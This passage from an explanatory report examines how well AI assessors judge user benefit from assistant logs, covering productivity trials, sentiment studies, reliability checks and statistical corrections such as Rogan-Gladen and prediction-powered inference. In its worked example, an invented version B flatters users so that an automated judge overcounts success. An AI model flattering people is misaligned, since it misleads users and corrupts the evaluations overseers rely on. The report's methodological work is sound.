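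The person with the largest factor in METR's study, about 11.6, ran 2.3 main agents at once on average. The person with the smallest, about 2.1, hardly ever ran more than one. Running agents in parallel may really save time, or it may make it easier to produce low-value work. It also complicates experiments. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that METR's measurements of time per task in its latest randomized study were unreliable for developers who ran agents in parallel.

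### Larger studies and newer models

Seven people at one organization can't represent programmers in general. METR has since used Anthropic Insights to study about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026, a period chosen to include the release of a new Claude model. Anthropic reports METR's early finding that newer models deliver a significant speedup over older ones. It also reports that Claude's time estimates correlated with actual times from an earlier study of developers. Anthropic doesn't say how large the speedup was or how strong the correlation was, and METR was still writing up its results when Anthropic published this summary.

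The finding is plausible, given how much coding agents have improved, but there are other possible explanations. People weren't randomly assigned to models, so they may give harder or longer tasks to a new model, and those who switch first may be more skilled. If newer models also write more code for the same request, Claude may overestimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The company with versions A and B doesn't have the first two problems but could have the third.

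Counting output instead of hours leads to similar difficulties. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate the effect on research. If a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, the models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. This is far less than an eightfold increase because coding is only part of research. The assumption about lines of code would fail if agents wrote wordier code. Kwa presents the estimate as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

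### Emotional conversations

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examines how the tone of people's messages changed during conversations in which they asked for emotional support. Hours and lines of code don't measure the benefit of these conversations. Anthropic started with about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 and found 131,484 in which people wanted something like coaching, counseling, companionship or relationship advice.

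For conversations with at least six messages from the user, Claude rated the sentiment of the first three and the last three on a scale from "very negative" (−1) to "very positive" (+1). On average, people ended slightly more positive than they began, though the most common result was no change.

Anthropic says it can't claim that these shifts represent lasting emotional benefits, because it analyzed only the language in single conversations. It also says the usual course of such conversations could produce the shifts. People begin by describing a problem, which sounds negative, and then discuss what to do about it in more neutral language. They may also end by saying thank you. The analysis would exclude someone who felt worse after two messages and left.

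Even when a user's mood improves, it might have improved without Claude. People tend to seek support when they feel particularly bad, and many would feel better an hour later anyway.

Sentiment also differs from wellbeing in a more basic way. Under the rating instructions in Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), the model was to ignore the subject and rate only the feeling expressed. For example, it was to rate "I feel such peace thinking about death" as positive. This is a consistent definition of sentiment, but anyone who used the scores to measure wellbeing would count a possible warning sign as an improvement.

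Anthropic tested the ratings mainly on film reviews and tweets. The model correctly classified 92.4% of a sample of film reviews, where it only had to separate positive from negative, and 67.6% of tweets, where neutral was also an option and the best system scored 73.4%. These tests show that the model can recognize tone, but none of them compared its ratings with how people said they felt.

Anthropic found it reassuring that conversations didn't generally turn more negative. It also checked the whole distribution for a group whose mood got much worse, which the average could have hidden, and found none. This is reasonable evidence against widespread downward spirals within a conversation. It doesn't rule out rare ones, or harm that builds up over weeks, because Anthropic didn't follow individual users over time.

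A team at the University of Oxford has since studied how people's feelings relate to Claude's behavior. According to Anthropic, the team's early results show that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. Claude's warmth may have cheered them up, but friendly users may also draw warmer replies. And since Claude judged both the users' feelings and its own warmth from the same text, one judgment may have influenced the other. Anthropic could settle whether warmth improves users' mood by randomly assigning some of them to a warmer version, but it would still have to ask them how they felt.

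### Predicting satisfaction with coding agents

Language models predicted customers' ratings of support chats moderately well. They have done worse with coding agents, where much of what matters happens in the code. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 36,000 sessions on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each time the agent stopped, the software invited the user to rate the agent from one to five stars. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and the average rating was 4.07.

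The team tried to predict the ratings in two ways. They gave a language model the whole session and asked for a score, and they trained simpler statistical models on 15 features, such as the user's tone, the number of messages, signs that the agent had misunderstood, and whether the agent had pushed code (uploaded it to the project's shared copy).

| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | Average error in stars |
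|---|---|---|
| Best statistical model | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Claude 4 | 0.23 | 1.70 |
| o3 | 0.22 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 | 2.05 |

Even the best of these is poor at predicting how satisfied an individual user will be. The language models also gave lower ratings than users did, and o3 rarely gave five stars. Newer models might do better, but some of the information they need may not be in the log, such as how much the user cared about the task. As with the support chats, a low score can also be more accurate than the user's own rating, for example when the model detects a bug that the user hasn't found yet.

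Behavior in the log is hard to interpret without the ratings. Sessions with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages than sessions with Claude Sonnet 4, and users also rated GPT-5 lower, so Chen and colleagues suggest that people were giving up early. Users sent more messages when the agent showed them its plan, which the team took as a sign of engagement. But in a sample of sessions with low ratings, sending many messages was a sign of frustration with repeated errors. Each interpretation may be right for its own sessions, but an assessor that always counted more messages as good, or always as bad, would be wrong in some of these cases.

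A user who sends version B one message and leaves may have got what she needed, or she may have given up. The company can find out which is more common by interviewing a random sample of such users, and it should do so for each version separately.

### Advice judged without knowing the user

A log may also leave out facts about the user that determine whether advice is good for them. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks for help getting in shape for a big event. A chatbot advises eating fewer calories and exercising more. This is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

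The researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 then scored the safety of each answer from one to seven, first for a generic user and then for a user with one of the profiles.

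Without a user profile, o3 scored the answers at about five, or "safe." With profiles of highly vulnerable users, it scored the same answers at about three, or "somewhat unsafe." With profiles of users with low vulnerability, its scores were about the same as without a profile or slightly higher. Leaving out the profile therefore made the advice look safer mainly for highly vulnerable users.

Users mention some of their circumstances, so the researchers added as many as five facts about the user to each question and collected new answers. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about three to almost four, but were still about a point below the scores o3 gave without the profile. Choosing the facts professionals considered most relevant, rather than those people said they would be most likely to mention, made no significant difference.

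Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody compared o3's scores with expert judgments. Some of the two-point drop may have occurred because o3 gives lower scores whenever it is shown a person in difficulty, whether or not the advice is bad for them. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but an assessor clearly can't account for an illness or a debt it hasn't been told about.

An overall average could easily hide such a gap. If one user in ten is highly vulnerable and the assessor scores advice to them two points too high, the average is wrong by only 0.2 points. Suppose version B tells users to withhold payment from their suppliers more often than version A does. If the advice is wrong, many users could afford a late fee, but someone already in debt might lose their electricity. An assessor with only the logs often couldn't tell these users apart. In the day-14 interview, the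 company could ask people whether they would agree to share relevant circumstances, then have the assessor score their logs with and without this information. If some users' scores fall sharply when the information is included, the company shouldn't rely on logs alone to decide whether version B is good for them.

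## Checking scores against people and outcomes

The company can check its assessor's scores in six ways. From weakest to strongest, it can check whether the scores stay the same on a second run, whether they stay the same when the prompt is reworded, and whether they agree with human readers, the users themselves, outcomes measured later, and the result of a randomized trial. The weak checks are worth doing first because they take little effort and can rule an assessor out. But an assessor can pass several of them and still be wrong about who benefited.

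### Running the assessor again

A second run takes minutes and needs no human labels. Researchers usually summarize the result as a reliability coefficient, which in its simplest form is

reliability = variance between users ÷ (variance between users + variance between runs)

Suppose users' scores have a variance of 1 and rerunning the assessor adds a variance of 0.5. Reliability is then 0.67. Averaging four runs cuts the added variance to 0.125 and raises reliability to 0.89. Reliability also depends on how much users differ. If the variance between them were only 0.1, the same noise in a single run would give a reliability of 0.17. Low reliability can therefore mean that the assessor is unstable or that the users are much alike.

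*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) tested three models on recordings and transcripts of 15 Polish call-center conversations. The team split the calls into 552 segments and ran each model on every segment four times. Their 213 measures ranged from simple counts to judgments of how the caller felt. The table shows how many of these measures had a reliability of at least 0.9, which the team called excellent.

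| Measures | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 213, single run | 46 (22%) | 88 (41%) | 126 (59%) |
| Emotion and tone (64) | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Engagement (46) | 17 | 24 | 44 |
| Lasting style and preferences (12) | 11 | 12 | 4 |
| All 213, average of four runs | 98 (46%) | 159 (75%) | 156 (73%) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best overall on a single run, but it was excellent on only 4 of the 64 measures of emotion and tone. It also did much worse than its predecessor on callers' style and preferences, so an update can make one measure less repeatable while improving most of the others. Some of the emotion results may be poor because people on short service calls tend to sound alike.

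Only 31 measures had excellent consistency in all three models, and every pair of models gave nearly identical values for only 9 of those. Two models can each be highly consistent and still disagree, so the company shouldn't switch models partway through a comparison.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. The reliable models in Marston and colleagues' study gave the same answer on every run, though choosing a refugee's main need is probably easier than rating a caller's mood on a scale.

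Scores need to be more repeatable for decisions about one user than for comparisons between large groups. If versions A and B each have 1,000 users, a rerun variance of 0.5 adds a standard error of only about 0.03 points to the difference between their averages. But the same variance typically shifts one user's score by about 0.7 points, which is too much for deciding which users need a call from support. Krzemińska and colleagues likewise argue that an unstable measure may be useful for analyzing many conversations but not for adapting a system to one person in real time.

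### Rewording the prompt

Rewording the prompt tests whether scores depend on its phrasing, and the evidence is mixed. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a measurement tool*, had OpenAI's models rate texts on qualities such as populism. They found that the ratings were highly stable across prompts with the same meaning, including very simple ones. But Ludwig and colleagues found that changing the model and the prompt could reverse the sign of an estimate.

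Both findings can be right, because two prompts can give the same result for nearly every user and still rank the versions differently. Suppose the original prompt yields 600 successes among 1,000 users of version A and 620 among 1,000 users of version B. A reworded prompt changes 10 of A's successes and 50 of B's to failures. The two prompts give the same result for 97% of users, but B is 20 successes ahead of A under the original prompt and 20 behind under the reworded one.

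The company should therefore write several versions of the prompt before it sees any results, then report the difference between A and B under each. If A scores higher under some prompts and B under others, the company can't tell from the scores which is better. Even if the same one scores higher under every prompt, the assessor may be repeating the same mistake, as Claude could have been when it estimated how long tasks would take.

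### Asking human readers

Asirvatham and colleagues make the most favorable case for AI measurement. They gathered more than 300 public, human-labeled datasets and tested GPT models on over 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a political speech was against immigration. They selected the datasets by fixed rules, which guards against choosing only datasets on which the models do well.

The best models had a median accuracy of 0.85. On about three-quarters of the questions, they agreed with people more than 70% of the time. At the tenth percentile, however, accuracy was around 0.5 or slightly higher, which is close to chance. The company can't know in advance whether its question is one of the easy ones, so it has to test the model on that question.

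People disagree with each other too, so the team also compared GPT-5 with individual human raters. They measured how closely GPT-5 matched the average human rating, and how closely each person matched the average of the others. GPT-5 did better than the typical person on 13 of 23 measures, worse on 3, and about the same on 7. But 21 of the 23 were ratings of a country's political institutions in a given year, which GPT-5 produced from its own knowledge. Only two involved reading a text, and GPT-5 did better than the typical person at judging politeness but worse at judging formality.

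Two of the three researchers did this work at OpenAI, whose models they were testing. Even so, the results on the 1,000 questions are good evidence that current models can usually recognize features visible in a text. A transcript often doesn't show whether someone benefited, and human readers have only the same transcript as the assessor.

An assessor can also agree with human raters for the wrong reason. To test for this, Asirvatham and colleagues propose removing everything about the environment from a speech and checking whether its "pro-environment" score falls. If it doesn't, the model is probably guessing from the speaker's general politics. Similarly, the company could delete every sentence about the result of a user's dispute but leave in her thanks. The assessor should then switch to "not enough evidence."

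### Asking the users

*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) compared AI ratings with people's ratings of their own experience. It used an existing dataset in which 25 older adults each chatted with a robot in Swedish for about seven minutes, then rated their satisfaction, enjoyment and interest, and how strange the chat had felt. Five language models read translated transcripts and rated the same things from the robot's point of view, for example whether "the human appeared to enjoy talking with me."

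| What people rated | Correlation with the models' ratings |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| Interest | 0.34 to 0.67 |
| Satisfaction | 0.18 to 0.65 |
| Comfort (strangeness, reversed) | −0.44 to −0.67 |

All five models tended to give higher comfort ratings to the people who had felt less comfortable. Their ratings were also very consistent. The two Claude models had reliabilities of at least 0.99, and changing the order of the questions or the description of the robot's character made no significant difference. The comfort ratings would therefore have passed checks for consistency.

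People who enjoy a conversation tend to show it in what they say, but they can easily keep a feeling of strangeness to themselves. That would explain a correlation near zero. Lockwood and colleagues explain a negative one by noting that some people found the robot both strange and enjoyable, and expressed this as curiosity about talking to a robot. The models seem to have treated curiosity as a sign of engagement, and engagement as a sign of comfort. Seven people reported both high strangeness and high enjoyment, and the models rated all seven as comfortable.

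The team saw something similar when four lab members talked to a robot running Claude. Two of them discussed consciousness and souls with it and afterwards rated strangeness five out of five, but Claude rated it one. Claude could detect discomfort that someone had put into words. When another lab member told the robot "I don't want to talk to you," Claude lowered its rating for enjoyment from four to two and raised its rating for strangeness from one to three.

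The negative correlation still needs confirming. It depends on a single question, the only one whose answers the researchers had to reverse, and a mistake in reversing them would also make the correlation negative. When the team tested the models on invented conversations, scores on the strangeness item moved in the opposite direction from the others as the conversations became happier. The team counts this as the same failure, but if those figures rate strangeness rather than comfort, a sensible rater would also have given happier conversations lower scores. The results from the four live conversations don't depend on any reversal, but four is a very small sample.

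A good correlation doesn't show that a model understood much. A simple program that scores emotional words had correlations of 0.67 for enjoyment and 0.56 for satisfaction, about as good as the language models. The company should check each construct separately, because an assessor that recognizes enjoyment well may be very poor at recognizing unease, loneliness or dependence.

### When people misjudge their own benefit

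When an assessor and a user disagree, the user may be wrong, depending on the question. Users are the best authority on how they felt, and they can usually report events, such as whether a refund arrived. They are much less reliable about how their month would have gone without the product.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they were producing, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Task substitution probably explains some of the gap between speed and value. But two of the questions about value produced different answers when they should have roughly matched.

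Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. But a better sample wouldn't fix the basic problem that respondents had to imagine doing a month's work without AI.

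The company can use interviews to check whether its assessor correctly identifies finished tasks and annoyed users. It shouldn't treat agreement between the user and the assessor about hours saved as confirmation, because both estimates may be guesses.

### Waiting for an outcome

A later outcome is more convincing if someone other than the user or the assessor records it. In the electricity dispute, such an outcome could be a refund on the user's next bill. For a computer program, it could be whether the code still passes its tests a month later.

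*Development and validation of large language model rating scales* (Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues) tested an AI measure of how engaged patients were in psychological therapy. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on their own computer, to keep the transcripts private. They had it rate transcripts of 1,131 sessions with 155 patients in Germany on 120 questions about engagement, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They kept eight of the questions, most of them about homework and other effort between sessions.

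The eight-question scale had a reliability of 0.95, but this is a different kind of reliability from the one in the call-center study. It shows that the eight answers are consistent with each other, perhaps partly because the questions are so similar. It doesn't show that another run would give the same scores.

The scale's correlations with other measures are more informative. It correlated at 0.41 with patients' own reports of motivation and at 0.39 with therapists' ratings of effort between sessions. Patients who scored as more engaged also tended to have fewer symptoms at session 25, about ten sessions after the average transcript (a correlation of −0.30). Patients and therapists don't agree closely with each other either. Their ratings of how well they worked together correlated at 0.42, and the AI scale correlated at 0.41 with the therapists' ratings of how well they worked together.

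Eberhardt and colleagues chose the eight questions partly because the answers correlated with these same measures, which would normally inflate the results. So they repeatedly chose questions using two-thirds of the patients and tested those questions on the remaining third. The link with later symptoms remained, but only barely, with a confidence interval that ended very close to zero.

This careful study supports using the scale to notice that a patient may be losing interest, but gives much weaker support for using it to measure how much therapy helped. The outcome is the patients' own later report of their symptoms. A correlation of −0.30 leaves about 91% of the variation in symptoms unexplained. People with milder problems may also find it easier to do their homework, and would have had fewer symptoms at session 25 anyway.

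Asirvatham and colleagues checked GPT's ratings against an outcome that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. They used GPT to collect online material about spending in US counties and to rate how willing people in each county were to borrow money. The ratings closely tracked county credit scores that researchers published only after the model's training data ended, so GPT couldn't have memorized them. But the test compared whole counties, and the ratings may have reflected which places were poor. The test doesn't show that GPT could rate one person's finances from one conversation.

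An assessor that predicts outcomes within each version can still get the comparison between versions wrong, as in the earlier example where B's politeness misled it. Checking outcomes only for version A would not have revealed this error to the company.

### Running a randomized trial

The most demanding check is to use the assessor in a randomized trial that also measures the benefit in a trusted way. If the trusted measure shows that version B saves users five minutes, the company can check whether the assessor gives the same result. This is close to how the company wants to use the assessor. But one trial provides only one difference to compare, so a match could be luck. The company would want several trials, including some that test changes that make the assistant more pleasant but no more useful.

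METR's 2025 trial shows that comparing estimates with measured outcomes can reveal large errors, though its estimates came from the people doing the work rather than an assessor. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points, which implies they believed it saved them around 20%.

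The developers knew the work and had just done it, yet on average they were wrong even about whether AI had helped. An assessor that perfectly reproduced their opinions would have passed a check against users' opinions despite being wrong about the actual outcomes.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and eventually collected data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). In July 2026, Kwa estimated a much larger speedup for Anthropic's researchers.

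METR believes that its second trial probably underestimated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some wouldn't take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, and another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made recruitment harder.

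Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. If an assessor had estimated a saving of more than 18% from these developers' ordinary logs, the trial wouldn't have shown that the estimate was wrong. The company could have the same problem if it asked customers to go without its assistant for a month, because those who relied on it most would be the most likely to refuse.

### One trial, several answers

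*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalyzed the public data from METR's first trial and exactly reproduced the 19% slowdown, which is the change in time for a typical task. Measured by total hours, the slowdown across the same 246 tasks is 24%.

The typical change in task time can differ from the change in total time. For example, two tasks might each take 100 minutes by hand, but 50 and 200 minutes with AI. One time halved and the other doubled, so the typical change is zero on a ratio scale, but total time rose from 200 minutes to 250, or 25%. Lijo attributes the gap in METR's data to a similar cause, since task times varied more with AI than without it.

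Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. If an assessor estimates the total hours a company saved, the fair comparison is with the 24%. Comparing the estimate with the other figure could make the assessor look five points off.

Both figures adjust for how long the developers expected each task to take. Without that adjustment, the increase in total hours is 34%, because the tasks assigned to AI happened to be longer (an average forecast of 116 minutes, against 106). Lijo also recalculated the interval around the 19% with a method better suited to only 16 developers, and it then just included zero. METR had already reported the 34% and tried other ways of calculating the interval, so this is more a warning about relying on one headline number than a refutation.

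The trial reveals surprisingly little about individual tasks. Each was done once, either with AI or without, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. A trial like this can check an assessor's average, but not whether the assessor picked out the right people or tasks.

It can also miss harm if it measures only time. Lijo gives the example of an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it. Those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but the share who got the right answer fell from 84.5% to 60.0%. The price of an error at which the two balance is

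minutes saved ÷ extra errors per task = 11.5 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes

Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer later would take less than 47 minutes. The company can do the same calculation for its assistant. If version B saves each user five minutes but sends a mistaken letter to one more user in every 50, it is worthwhile only if correcting a mistaken letter takes less than 250 minutes.

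### Linking survey answers to logs

Few companies can run a trial for every claim they want to make. A cheaper design is to survey people and link their answers to their logs, as Anthropic did for its Economic Index in 2026. Anthropic asked people how AI was affecting their work and matched about 9,700 people's answers with a random sample of up to 20 sessions per person, mostly from the second half of May. It left out anyone with fewer than five sessions. Claude classified how people used it in those sessions.

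Most respondents said AI made them faster (86%) and that they were learning more (68%). People who more often handed whole tasks to Claude were more likely to say that AI was making their skills more valuable, and about as likely as others to say they were learning. Anthropic points out that these are self-assessments, and that people's skills could be eroding even as they report learning more.

The study relates people's habits to their opinions. It doesn't test an AI assessor, because it doesn't compare Claude's estimate of how much someone benefited with that person's own answer. But it already does the hardest part of such a test, which is linking the two kinds of data with privacy protections.

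For the design to validate the scores, the assessor would have to score the benefit in each person's sessions without seeing their survey answers, and the survey would have to ask about the benefit in those sessions. "Has AI made you faster?" covers months of work and perhaps several companies' products, while a sample of 20 sessions from a heavy user might include none that the person had in mind. It would be better to pick one sampled session, remind the person of the task, and ask what happened next.

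Researchers could then calculate agreement separately for each construct and each group of users. Only 12% of the sample were women, but these more than 1,100 people should be enough to show whether the assessor makes larger errors for women. People who ignored the survey or rarely used Claude would still be missing.

Even perfect agreement would only show that the assessor can predict what people say. For a few hundred randomly chosen respondents, the researchers could also measure an outcome, such as whether a document needed correcting or how well someone did on a test without Claude. If they randomly gave some people a different version of Claude, they could check whether the assessor's scores and the outcomes showed the same difference between versions.

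### Matching claims to checks

The table below gives the minimum check needed to support each claim. In every case, the company should also rerun the assessor with the same prompt and with a reworded one, since both take almost no effort.

| Claim | Least check that would support it | Why less isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Users sounded pleased | Agreement with human readers | A misreading can be the same on every run |
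| Users were satisfied | Agreement with users' own ratings, including a sample of people who don't normally leave one | Polite people can be dissatisfied |
| Users felt at ease | Agreement with users' answers to several questions about comfort | People may not mention their unease |
| Users finished their tasks | Agreement with a record of the result, or with an interview once the user knows it | The log often ends too soon |
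| Users can now do something new | Agreement with a later test, with the assistant switched off | People can feel they are learning when they aren't |
| One group benefits more than another | Agreement with outcomes in each group | The assessor may miss more successes in one of them |
| Version B helps more users than version A | Random assignment, plus a calibration sample of outcomes from both versions | The assessor's errors may differ between versions |
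| The assistant saves users 30% of their time | A randomized trial against no assistant that times the whole task and counts errors | Users and assessors can only guess how long the work would have taken |
| The assistant improves users' wellbeing | A randomized trial against no assistant, with questionnaires weeks later | Many people would have felt better anyway |

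## Correcting totals and stating uncertainty

The company can use trusted labels both to measure how often an assessor is wrong and to correct its totals. Here a user counts as having benefited if human readers give her day-14 interview a four or a five on the rubric. The assessor sees only her log and answers yes or no. The company has logs from 5,000 users of each version but can afford to interview only another 200 users per version.

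### Why a good assessor gives a wrong total

In this invented example, each version really helps 60% of its users. The assessor's sensitivity is 0.90 for both versions. Its specificity is 0.80 for version A but 0.65 for version B, because B flatters its users more, and their cheerful replies look like success.

Among 100 users of version A, the assessor counts 54 of the 60 who benefited (90%) and wrongly counts 8 of the 40 who didn't (20%). It therefore reports 62%. In general,

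observed share = (true share × sensitivity) + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

For version B, the same sum is 54 + 14, or 68%. The raw scores show a six-point improvement when there is none.

The size of the error also depends on the true share. With version A's error rates, the assessor would report 34% if the true share were 20%, and 83% if it were 90%. The reported share would be correct only if the true share were two-thirds, because the false yeses and false noes would then cancel out. Raw scores therefore make bad products look better than they are and very good ones look worse.

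Solving the equation for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For version A it gives (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 ÷ 0.70 = 60%.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect assessor and 0 for one that says yes equally often whether or not people benefited. Dividing by J restores real differences to their full size, but it also magnifies errors. If J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes ten points in the corrected share.

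### Uncertainty from the calibration sample

The company knows sensitivity and specificity only from its interviews, so they are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that takes this into account. The variance of the corrected share is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] ÷ J²

where p is the observed share among n scored users, t is the corrected share, s is sensitivity and c is specificity. The calibration sample contains m₁ people who benefited and m₀ who didn't. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance in each direction. (Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that improve the interval when samples are small.)

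If 120 of the 200 interviewed users of version A benefited and 80 didn't, the three terms in the brackets are about 0.00005, 0.00032 and 0.00027. The corrected result is 60%, give or take 7 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the interviews, so scoring more logs would hardly narrow the interval. The raw result is 62%, give or take 1.3 points, a much narrower interval that excludes the true value.

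Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 scored cases and 200 calibration cases. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true share, except at a few values where the errors happened to cancel out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The correction also reduced bias for all six models they tested on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI answers is better.

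Correcting the score removes bias, but it isn't always worth doing. If the company ignored the assessor and took the share of the 200 interviewed users who benefited, it would get 60% give or take 6.8 points, a slightly smaller margin of error than the corrected score has. Lee and colleagues find that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before there is any true share at which their correction does better than the human labels alone. At 90%, it improves on them when the true share is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to help, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

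### Sharing one calibration between versions

To save money, the company might interview only users of version A and apply what it learns to both versions. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows this in principle. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased even if the share of successes in the calibration sample differs from the share in the data being corrected, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

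Here they differ. With version A's calibration, version B's corrected share is (0.68 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 68.6%. With its own calibration, it is (0.68 + 0.65 − 1) ÷ 0.55 = 60%. Sharing the calibration increases the false gain from 6 points to 8.6. When both versions use the same specificity, it cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the raw difference divided by J. That division magnifies the difference whether it is real or comes from flattery.

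Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives a formula for this error. Applied to version B, it is

error = [true share × change in sensitivity − (1 − true share) × change in specificity] ÷ J

Each change is version B's value minus version A's, and J is the value for version A. Sensitivity doesn't change and specificity falls by 0.15, so the error is 0.4 × 0.15 ÷ 0.70, or 8.6 percentage points.

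With shared calibration, the company would wrongly report a gain of 8.6 points, give or take about 3. With separate calibration, it would report no gain, give or take 12. Readers could not detect the error from the interval, which is much narrower for the wrong answer.

Fiedler recommends calculating J for each version and checking whether the two values differ. In this example they are 0.70 and 0.55. But with 200 interviews per version, the difference of 0.15 has a margin of error of 0.16, so the company couldn't rule out that the assessor works equally well on both. As Fiedler says, the interval for the difference must include zero before the versions can share a calibration, but an interval that includes zero doesn't show that sharing is safe.

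The same thing happened when Fiedler had two real AI judges assess the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro. This benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions with known answers, so anyone can check the judges' totals. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Biology | Math |
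|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, sharing Qwen's calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

In biology, the judge recognized 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, a difference clearly larger than chance would explain, so a check would have shown that the two models should not share a calibration. In math, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared calibration still produced a confident false result.

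The mechanism will carry over to other products because it follows from the arithmetic, but the size of the errors won't, since these results come from small models and a few subjects on one benchmark. A company testing a change in its assistant's tone has particular reason to expect the assessor's errors to change too.

### Subtracting the average error

Another approach skips sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure the assessor's average error directly and subtract it:

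corrected share = assessor's average over the logs − average of (assessor's score − trusted label) in the calibration sample

Among the 200 interviewed users of version A, the assessor counts 124 (62%) as having benefited, but 120 (60%) did. The company therefore subtracts 2 percentage points from the assessor's 62% and gets 60%. For version B, the assessor counts 136 (68%) as having benefited when 120 did, so the company subtracts 8 points and also gets 60%. The method works just as well for average scores on a one-to-five scale. When logs show no result, the company can count "not enough evidence" as no benefit, as long as it does so everywhere, because the calibration sample then measures how many benefits this misses.

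The variance has two parts:

(variance of the assessor's errors ÷ number of interviews) + (variance of the assessor's scores ÷ number of logs)

With thousands of logs, the second part is tiny. The result is more precise than interviews alone if the assessor's errors vary less than the trusted labels do, but it can be less precise if the assessor is poor.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, that determines how much the assessor counts:

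corrected share = average trusted label + λ × (assessor's average over the logs − assessor's average in the calibration sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the interviews. The software sets λ to the value that makes the interval narrowest, here about 0.7 for version A and 0.6 for version B. The table compares all the methods, assuming the samples come out exactly as expected.

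| Method | Version A | Version B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 62% ± 1.3 | 68% ± 1.3 | +6 ± 1.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, A's calibration for both | 60% ± 7.1 | 68.6% ± 6.8 | +8.6 ± 2.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | 60% ± 7.1 | 60% ± 9.9 | 0 ± 12.1 |
| Interviews alone | 60% ± 6.8 | 60% ± 6.8 | 0 ± 9.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% ± 5.4 | 60% ± 6.2 | 0 ± 8.2 |
| PPI++ | 60% ± 4.9 | 60% ± 5.6 | 0 ± 7.4 |

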